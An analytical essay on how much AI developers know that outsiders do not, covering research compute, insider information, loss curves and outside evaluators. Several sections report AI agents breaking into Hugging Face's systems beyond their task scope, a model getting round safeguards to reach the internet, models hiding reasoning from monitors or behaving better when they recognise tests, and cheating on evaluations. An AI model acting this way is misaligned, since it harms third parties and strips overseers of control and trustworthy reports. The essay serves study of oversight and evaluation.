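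The OpenAI row is less certain than the others. It relies on press reports of documents that the company showed investors in September 2024, which included a projection for the rest of the year. In those reports, the $1 billion for research computing was one year's portion of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, and a longer period would make the total cost larger. Without its video models, MiniMax's share would be about 12 per cent, close to the other two.

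If followers could copy what works, they should be able to skip most experiments and spend more of their money on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction to some extent, but Z.ai does not. Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to draw a conclusion. At the least, Z.ai either could not or chose not to rely mainly on other people's results, since it spent about seven dollars on other research computing for every dollar on final runs.

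The $1.35 million in the illustration above covered only a final run. A developer would need about $6 million in total if it divided its spending as MiniMax did, or about $14 million if it divided it as OpenAI did. Rivals who already knew which trials to skip could save most of the spending beyond the final run.

The leaders' budgets for this kind of work have probably grown a lot since then. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's committed computing spending for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple the 2025 amount, although much of the money will go to serving customers.

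### What past inventions cost

Most of the methods in today's models came from experiments that used little compute by current standards. Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining innovations and added up the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. About half would have been possible for a group that never used more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or that owned only eight H100 chips. Nine needed almost no compute because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, and checking that the answer is the same doesn't require training a model.

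The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total. A single H100 running at 40 per cent of its top speed could repeat all of them in about 28 hours, for less than $100 at current rental prices. This is the access effect at its strongest, because a student can now reproduce this foundational work themselves, including the mistakes.

Barnett found that the compute used to develop new inventions, excluding those that needed almost none, grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the compute a dollar buys grew about 1.3-fold. So the cost of a typical new invention roughly doubled each year, even as old ones became cheaper to repeat. If the trend continues, the median invention of 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP. That would take roughly a thousand H100s a month and cost $1 million to $2 million at the same prices, a large expense for a university but a very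 small one for OpenAI.

However, researchers tend to use whatever computing power they have, so some of this growth may reflect bigger budgets rather than harder problems. Barnett expects that people with fewer chips would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. Even with limited computing power, DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, though he warns that companies are more likely to cite their own work.

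His figures also leave out the most expensive part of research, because he counted only experiments published with a successful idea. If a group tried ten ideas at equal cost and one worked, finding it cost ten times what he recorded. He also left out most of the later work that checked whether an idea still helped in larger models, all private work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all of post-training. His estimates are therefore a lower bound on what researchers spent, and they are weak evidence of what frontier research costs now.

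### Lessons that need a large run

Cheaper chips clearly help outsiders learn by trial and error. Outsiders can repeat published work and tune small models thoroughly enough to choose between designs. They also make their own mistakes, and Polanyi would expect them to gain judgement not found in manuals by doing so. Anyone willing to work with models the size of GPT-2 can now get years of this practice for the price of a car.

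Some lessons cannot be learned from small models. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Conversely, training on human feedback and training a model to reason would probably have seemed a waste of time to someone who tried them on GPT-2, yet both are very important for later models.

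Other problems appear only when thousands of chips work on the same model. One of the inventions in Barnett's catalogue, ZeRO, saves memory by spreading the data structures used to train a model across many chips. Testing it took almost no arithmetic but used about as much hardware as fifty H100s provide. An outsider could not have tested it by running a few chips for longer.

This kind of know-how should spread more slowly than abilities do. Suppose a lesson comes only from a $1 billion run and an outsider can spend $100 million. If the outsider only wants to match the model from that run, cheaper chips and better methods both help, and at the rates assumed earlier it will have to wait about 1.6 years. If it wants to learn what goes wrong in a run of that size, it needs the same number of operations, so better methods do not help. It then has to wait almost seven years for chips to become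 ten times cheaper.

A newcomer with equal funds would not have to wait for prices to fall, but it would still have to run its own large tests, some of which depend on the results of earlier ones. The leader's most useful record may be a list of ideas that failed at full scale. Companies rarely publish such lists and customers cannot infer them from the finished model, so a rival without one may spend months repeating the failures.

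## What insiders learn early and what has surprised them

A developer's staff can read its list of failed ideas, and they use its models before anyone outside does. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tries to estimate how much this inside information is worth and compares it to owning a crystal ball.

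### A crystal ball that sees 2.5 months ahead

Shlegeris guesses that learning now everything he would otherwise know 2.5 months from now, rumours included, would be as useful to him as working at a frontier developer with the private information employees normally get. The employees he asked tended to give a similar answer, but he asked them informally and would like someone to run a proper survey.

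The guess applies to an unusually well-connected outsider. Shlegeris talks to developers' researchers all the time, and a few seem to have leaked important secrets to him. The job would be worth more months to someone who knows no insiders. Even an employee would not learn everything, because companies keep some projects from most of their staff, and employees mostly have to wait for news of other developers like anyone else. Shlegeris thinks a technical job would close more than half the gap in knowledge between an outsider like him and the chief executive.

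He also values information only for making AI safer, so he ranks safety practice first. Employees know how their company trains models to behave, which problems keep coming up, how it prevents misuse, and whether the people in charge would react well to evidence of danger. Very little is public about how frontier developers shape a model's character, for example. Early knowledge of what new models can do comes second. Algorithms and network design come last, because he thinks no publicly known design change since GPT-1 has mattered for understanding alignment, meaning whether a model tries to do what people want.

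Someone who wanted to build a frontier model might well reverse that order, because a trick that halves the cost of training would be very valuable to them and almost no use to Shlegeris. His 2.5 months is therefore not an estimate of how long a newcomer would need in the equal-funds test. Even for his own purpose, the evidence is mixed. Some employees he knows changed their views on the risks moderately after seeing how their company trains its models, while others told him the private information made little difference.

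The individual cases vary much more than a single average suggests. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the right balance between parameters and training data before DeepMind published it in 2022. For reasoning models, Shlegeris counts ten months of secrecy, from the first reports of a project called Q* in November 2023 to the release of o1-preview. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) recalls that the first convincing results came in mid-2023, which would make the head start more than a year. DeepSeek followed about four months after the release. Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about the approach.

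Insiders also failed to foresee some developments. ChatGPT's success seems to have surprised the people who built it, and DeepSeek's V3 model was better than most employees of American developers had expected.

### Models that stay inside

Shlegeris thought competition was shrinking the insiders' advantage, because it was no longer practical for a developer to keep a leading model to itself for seven months. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*, an August 2025 commentary, predicted the opposite. OpenAI had just released GPT-5, but it also had a model that had reached gold-medal standard in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition and did not plan to release it for months.

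According to the commentary, once a model can do the work of engineers and researchers, its developer has an incentive not to sell it, because doing so would also speed up competitors' research. This incentive grows as the models become more useful. Google already had a coding assistant trained on its own data and reserved for its own staff. A thief would also gain more from a newly trained internal model than from one about to go on sale.

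Shlegeris expected the pressure to release models to disappear if one company pulled clearly ahead, perhaps because its own models were speeding up its research. He worried that outsiders would then know least when information mattered most. He also pointed out that developers increasingly sell finished applications, such as research assistants and coding agents, which reveal less about the underlying model. California already requires companies to report to a state office every three months on the risks of models they use internally, but that does not give outside researchers access.

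*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), a November 2026 Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, described a gap that had opened for another reason. Its sources said that OpenAI and Anthropic had internal models far more powerful than those on sale, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins in training.

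The report does not name its sources or measure the gap, so "far more powerful" could mean many things. There were some public signs of the gap. Mills says that a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped to prove hundreds of other results. Outsiders could read such proofs but could not find out what else the models could do.

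### How early use could compound

A private model may also help its owner build the next one. Two days after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads its coding product Codex, wrote that Astra had probably been the company's "biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". He said productivity had risen so much that his team brought some of its plans forward by six months. The newsletter essay *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes this remark and asks what would happen if every new model had such an effect. Sottiaux was promoting a product his company had just put on sale, and nobody can check what his team would have achieved without it.

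OpenAI's usage records show that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. An agent here is a model that uses software tools to carry out a long task by itself. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. That comes to about $150,000 over a working year, compared with the roughly $350,000 that a junior research scientist there earns. Each active experimenter was also running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.

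Liberty acknowledges that none of this shows that research went three times as fast. Agents may do work that nobody would have paid a person to do, and people have to check the results. What matters for the equal-funds test is that a newcomer could afford the same amount of agent work but could not buy it from the same model. Until OpenAI released Astra, a rival had to use the best model on the market or one it had trained itself.

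Whether such an advantage grows depends on how much of it rivals win back between one model and the next. We can write this as

next lead = lead × (1 + g − d)

Here the lead is the number of months a developer has its best model to itself. Each month of private use adds g months of progress, and rivals recover a share d of the lead through publications, hiring and copying before the next model is ready. Suppose the lead is three months and d is 0.5. If g is 0.2, the next lead is 2.1 months and the one after that about 1.5. If g is 0.6, the lead grows to 3.3 months and then to about 3.6.

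Nobody has measured g or d. Sottiaux was talking about only some of the plans for one group of products. If three months of using Astra had moved all of OpenAI's work forward by six months, g would be 2 and no rival could ever keep up. The measured lag of open models cannot settle the question either, because a private lead could grow while the public one stayed the same.

A model can also improve things other than its successor. Liberty cites OpenAI's claim that AI-written programs for its new chip ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those by human experts on selected parts of two open models. Using thousands of agents well is also a skill, and a company that has organised its work around a slightly weaker model may get more out of it than a rival gets from a better one. A newcomer could start learning this skill immediately by renting public models, as Meta does. Meta reportedly spends billions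 of dollars a year on Claude.

Anthropic plans to slow this process slightly. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving capabilities. If the company would otherwise have three months of private use, the wait removes about 15 per cent of it. Anthropic also put off pretraining its next model until at least January 2027 to deal with safety and security concerns. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no particular incident had prompted the delay.

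### What the loss curves revealed

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published one of the records that only insiders had been able to see. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gave the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out text. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

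The measure, called log-perplexity, is the same quantity as the loss in the scaling laws. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. Log-perplexity is the average of this value over every token. Calculating e^(−loss) converts it back to a typical probability for the correct token. The table combines this probability with the abilities that OpenAI associates with each level, as listed in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*.

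| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Not yet known |

GPT-4 and a model that could answer questions mathematicians had worked on for years differ by seven percentage points in average accuracy at guessing tokens. Most tokens in any text are easy to guess, so a small change in the average can hide a large change on the few that require real thought.

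*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a study for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out one internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI's staff could have seen this change for most of the year before anyone outside had the figures. At the new rate, 2.5 months of foresight covers as much improvement in loss as nearly 18 months did at the old one, which illustrates Shlegeris's warning that his yardstick varies in size.

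The acceleration may be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it, and that OpenAI admits the held-out text sample is small. The company also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the figures correct for that. The test text comes from OpenAI's own code, so a model trained on more code might do better on it without improving as much elsewhere. Raschka would like to see the curve plotted against training compute, which would help show how much of the improvement came from larger runs and how much from better methods. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI attributes most of it to long-term research and investment in compute, and only part to automation.

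Anthropic replied on 4 December with its own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but stresses that it doesn't account for the reinforcement learning that follows. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, published by the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives some of his figures, which compare the loss of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI capability index.

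| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss, and the other three models' losses were indistinguishable, yet o3 scored 22 points more than GPT-4o and 12 more than GPT-4.5. Across three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, scores rose from 130 to 140 with almost no change in loss. Much of the progress from GPT-4o to o3, and from one Sonnet to the next, therefore came from post-training.

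The IT之家 report also says Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3 was 4.6 × 10^26. If both figures are right, Anthropic was building better models with less than a quarter of the training compute xAI had used a year or so earlier. The field had improved its methods in the meantime, the largest Claude models may have exceeded 10^26 FLOP, and Anthropic also spent heavily on experiments that the figure leaves out. Even so, the size of the final training runs alone doesn't easily explain why the Claude models were better. Before the disclosure, researchers comparing developers' efficiency had to guess at Anthropic's figure.

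### Abilities that nobody named beforehand

Insiders could see the loss falling but could not tell from it what the models would be able to do. Pachocki writes that it was not obvious in advance that particular abilities would appear at particular levels of loss. He expects more abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68. According to Free Press Journal, he says that OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

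The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, went further, saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear where on the curve. That is hard to verify because developers do not publish most of their forecasts. OpenAI's registered forecasts for GPT-4 were mostly accurate, but they concerned scores on a programming test the company had already chosen, and forecasting a score is much easier than working out which tests to prepare.

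Mathematics was a partial exception because OpenAI had been looking for this ability, though its staff apparently did not know when it would come. The company had given its models open problems for more than a year. After it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, answers began to appear one after another in a single internal chat thread. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki says OpenAI believes it could make its models even better at mathematical research if it concentrated on that, but has given priority to automating AI research and alignment.

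Hacking ability is a less clear case of surprise. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company said it had not explicitly trained the model to do this, and that the skill had come from general improvements. Anthropic's staff may still have expected it, since developers can foresee side effects they don't aim for. But a complete list of what the company had trained the model to do would not have revealed the ability, so someone had to test for it. Shlegeris notes that Anthropic published its test results about a month after it began using the model internally, so outsiders soon learned the main facts, even though they could not use the model.

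Pachocki describes deep learning as largely an experimental science. He writes that his company tries to make testable predictions, but that its largest training runs are experiments and "we are sometimes surprised by their results". He adds that results become harder to interpret as models get more capable, partly because current methods improve easily measured abilities faster than others.

These surprises limit what insiders know about the next model, but insiders still have an advantage over everyone else. If a new model surprises employees in March and outsiders in June, the employees learned about it three months earlier.

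### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The most serious surprise of 2026 was how models behaved. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face therefore knew about the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible, although only OpenAI had the agents' records.

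According to *Behind the Curtain*, an Axios column (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), investigators later found that OpenAI had given the agents a benchmark to solve, but they targeted an outside company's systems instead. One agent acknowledged in its written reasoning that this was outside the intended scope, but justified continuing on the grounds that the task was impossible and its "peers" were doing the same. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

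No outsider could have explained the attack without OpenAI's records, and METR needed the company's cooperation to read them. But even OpenAI's staff did not necessarily know what was in them. The records were so extensive that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. A developer that runs thousands of agents at once may have far more evidence about their behaviour than its staff can read.

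The agents kept to the rule against deceiving people to get access. They broke other rules, although OpenAI had taught them the values behind those in different settings. Pachocki concludes that reinforcement learning for good behaviour works well on average, but depends on which situations the training happens to cover and how the model generalises from them. OpenAI knew what it had taught the agents but could not tell in advance how much would carry over.

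After the attack, OpenAI slowed its most advanced training while it strengthened security. In September it had to delay training again because, as Lotz reports, an internal model got round the company's safeguards and accessed the internet without permission. By then OpenAI had far more reason to expect such behaviour than in July, and more information about it than anyone else, but its safeguards still failed.

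### Reading what a model is thinking

OpenAI's main method for catching such behaviour is to read the chain of thought, the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before it answers. The method depends on rewarding the model during training only for the outcome of its reasoning and never judging the reasoning itself, so that the model has no direct incentive to conceal anything there. Pachocki says that OpenAI hid most of o1-preview's reasoning from customers mainly to avoid pressure to make the reasoning look acceptable, and secondarily to prevent distillation.

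This gave OpenAI an advantage that outsiders could not buy, because its staff could study how its models reasoned while customers saw only a small part of that reasoning. Pachocki now reports that studying the reasoning is becoming less dependable. Models increasingly mix it with messages to people and other agents, and developers do have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at controlling what they write while they reason, and better pretraining lets them solve more problems without writing anything down. Kaplan reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling the content of its chain of thought when asked. Mills' sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely or write a cover story for whoever is monitoring them.

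Tests of behaviour have a related problem. Anthropic's larger recent models get lower, and therefore better, scores on its automated measure of misaligned behaviour: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But IT之家 also reports Kaplan's warning that models have become more likely to recognise a test, so some of the improvement may come from models that behave better when they detect one. An outsider who had all of Anthropic's scores would face the same uncertainty.

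Some of the people in charge admit that there is much they do not know. Pachocki writes that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of how its models generalise and is unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. VandeHei and Allen quote Sam Altman as saying, shortly before Astra's release, that "no one fully understands the consequences of this". Altman's remark reveals little about his company's technical knowledge, because it was about the effects of AI in general and came in an announcement that also promoted a new product. Pachocki's is more informative because he names what he cannot predict, but he was also arguing for slower development, and that argument is stronger if developers know little.

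Such admissions describe how well developers understand their models, but an epistemic advantage depends on whether they understand them better than outsiders do. OpenAI may be unable to explain why its agents attacked Hugging Face and still know much more about them than a university group does. In that case the public should not put much trust in either OpenAI's assurances or the outsiders' guesses.

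Every frontier developer now has an interpretability team, which tries to replace guesswork by looking inside the network. The transplants of attention patterns between checkpoints are one example of this research. Google DeepMind has released a large set of interpretability tools, which it compares to a microscope, for its open models. The tools are meant partly to find cases where a model's stated reasoning does not match what is going on inside it. Evan Hubinger, who leads work on testing alignment at Anthropic, wrote in September that checking models for hidden problems was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, perhaps including interpretability.

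DeepMind's tools are public, so a university researcher can practise on the same open models as DeepMind's own staff. Using such methods on an unreleased frontier model requires access to its parameters, which only the developer can grant.

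## What outside evaluators can check for themselves

Anyone with access to a model and the skill to test it can learn some of what its developer knows about it. Hacking ability is the best-documented example. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) got access to the model and tested it.

### A simulated attack with no defenders

AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, and later used the same attack to measure how far open models lag. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

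In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, where the earlier version had failed.

With only ten attempts, a model that succeeds in 3 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. If two models each had a true success rate of about 50 per cent, their results would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that AISI's first figure for GPT-5.5 was 2 of 10, which is practically the same result as 3. The newer Mythos's success on Cooling Tower is further evidence that it really was better than the older one.

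The tests confirmed that Mythos Preview can attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself once someone has given it access. They could not show how it would do against a well-defended network, because the simulated one had no staff looking for intruders, no defensive software, and no penalty for setting off alarms. But the tests may also have understated the danger. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, and the model was still improving at that limit, so an attacker with more money might get further.

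Some of AISI's other tests had become too easy. AISI estimates the length of task that a model can complete reliably, but only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, so AISI could not tell where the model's reliability would begin to fall. Anthropic, like anyone else, would need harder tests to learn that or how the model would do against real defenders, because it cannot learn either just from having trained the model.

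### Checking Anthropic's claim from public evidence

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview using almost entirely public evidence. Anthropic had said the model was much better at finding flaws in software and at turning known flaws into working attacks.

The claim about working attacks held up. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 per cent range: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). According to the review, some people had seen little difference between the two models because some tests had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and because both models were near the maximum score on several benchmarks.

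The claim about finding flaws was harder to check, because no public benchmark was difficult enough. Epoch AI instead counted the serious flaws that 21 organisations had recorded. The total was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the organisations were probably searching much harder than before. A start-up called AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Other AI tools had already searched that code, so there may have been little left to find.

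Epoch AI concluded that the model was very good at finding flaws, but that nobody could tell from public evidence how much better it was than earlier models given the same budget. Its clearer advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

A fairly simple experiment could settle the rest by giving Mythos Preview and an older model the same code and the same budget, then counting what each finds. Anthropic could run this experiment at any time, but outsiders would need access, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations. Epoch AI's check of the other claim was not fully independent, because the index included results that Anthropic and OpenAI had measured on their own tests.

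### Safeguards that change after the test

Safeguards are harder to check than abilities, because a developer can keep changing them up to and after release. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public and relied on safeguards to stop people from using it for serious hacking. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI's experts found a general way round these safeguards within hours. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, and that outside testers it had brought in confirmed that the final version blocked every serious attack they had verified. But AISI could not properly run the tests it needed to verify that version.

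AISI found a weakness that OpenAI needed to fix, which is evidence that a developer's own testing can miss things. The final safeguards may well have been sound, but the only independent result available to the public was for an earlier version. To check the fix, AISI would have needed a working copy of the final system and enough time, but none of OpenAI's training know-how.

### Four levels of access

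How much an outsider can learn depends on what the developer provides. The table shows roughly what each of four levels of access adds for each of the five kinds of knowledge.

| Kind of knowledge | Public use | Early use | Use without safeguards | Training records and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to train a model | Very little | Very little | Very little | Potentially a lot |
| What the next model will be able to do | Extrapolation from past models | Test results before release | Abilities that refusals would hide | Forecasts and results from unreleased models |
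| Why capabilities appear | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Experiments on saved checkpoints |
| How finished models behave | The tester's own conversations | The same, but sooner | Behaviour that filters would block | Logs of internal use |
| How to make models safe | Whether the safeguards resist attack | Whether they do so before release | How much depends on them | What in training caused a problem |

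Early access to a model mainly gives outside evaluators more time. Access without safeguards matters because they can't tell from a refusal whether the model could have done the task.

Access to training records and staff makes the biggest difference to what outside evaluators can check. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face intrusion, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on procedures, such as whether a company monitors all its internal uses of a model, which evaluators cannot establish by questioning the model. Apollo does this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its argument about timing is hard to dispute.

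Evaluators who have access can still be surprised. AISI disclosed that during a routine hacking test, agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. It later examined why Claude Mythos 5 behaved this way. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks through software the victims relied on more often than earlier OpenAI models did. AISI also found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, so an outsider who reads only the final scores can badly misjudge what a model did.

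### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR has probably seen more of the developers' internal records than any other outsider. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models, including the unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Between August and October, METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

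METR saw test results for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and it interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The main result, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

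The result is less firm than that range suggests. Lorica notes that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers.

Still, the study is a rare chance to compare what skilled outsiders believed before and after they got access. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and the pace had otherwise stayed the same. The unreleased models made this much harder to argue. He also says that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. METR was skilled at measuring AI progress but lacked the data. On this question, a large part of Anthropic's advantage disappeared within 11 weeks.

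METR could check much more than its readers can. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions are some evidence that Anthropic's records contain know-how that rivals lack, although a cautious company would also redact doubtful cases. Rodriguez observes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

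In its August risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached its early-warning threshold, the point at which AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Although Anthropic had the evidence first and knew more about how its models were made, outsiders who saw much of the same evidence could reasonably disagree about what it meant.

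### Evaluators with a desk in the building

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. By December, Anthropic had come closer than OpenAI to doing so.

According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may dispute these in public without revealing the withheld information.

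Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. But the company excludes architecture, so it means to close only part of that gap. METR can probably judge most risks without knowing the details of the network's design, but it could not fully check a claim that Anthropic's design was better than a rival's. Without customer data, it also cannot see how people use the models.

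Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Another evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, which will pay for its evaluation work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing against such commercial ties.

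OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with four organisations:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models might covertly work against their developers, and whether the company's safeguards would notice.
- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed.
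- Transluce has six weeks to review the tests that OpenAI uses to measure the alignment of its models.
- Goodfire studies what happens inside the models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

The evaluators can get checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each assignment requires. As written, these terms go further than Anthropic's in one respect, since source code would normally reveal a model's design. But an evaluator who can see only what the assignment requires is less likely to find a problem that nobody suspected.

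The main complaint is about contact with staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. The NPR report, carried by Boise State Public Radio as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), adds that if Apollo is contacted by an employee who is not on an approved list, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further condition that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say so if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

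The history of the TEA laser suggests these limits could matter a lot, because an evaluator, like Collins's physicists, may need to talk to the people who did the work, if only to learn which records deserve attention. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside groups investigating the Hugging Face attack, said the company had overpromised employee-like access and wanted to walk that back. He is not neutral, since OpenAI had recently fired him, but few people are better placed to know what such evaluators need.

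### What the law can require

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators and can end the arrangements. The White House accord of 29 September does not change this much, because it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI agreed in the accord to independent evaluation, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its new programme supports that commitment.

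Laws transfer less detailed knowledge so far, though they don't depend on a company's goodwill:

| Rule or promise | What outsiders get | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, and reports to the state on serious incidents and the risks of internal use | In force |
| Illinois's audit law | Audits of developers | Audits begin in 2028 |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission can request information and evaluate models itself | In force |
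| White House accord | Independent evaluation | Voluntary |
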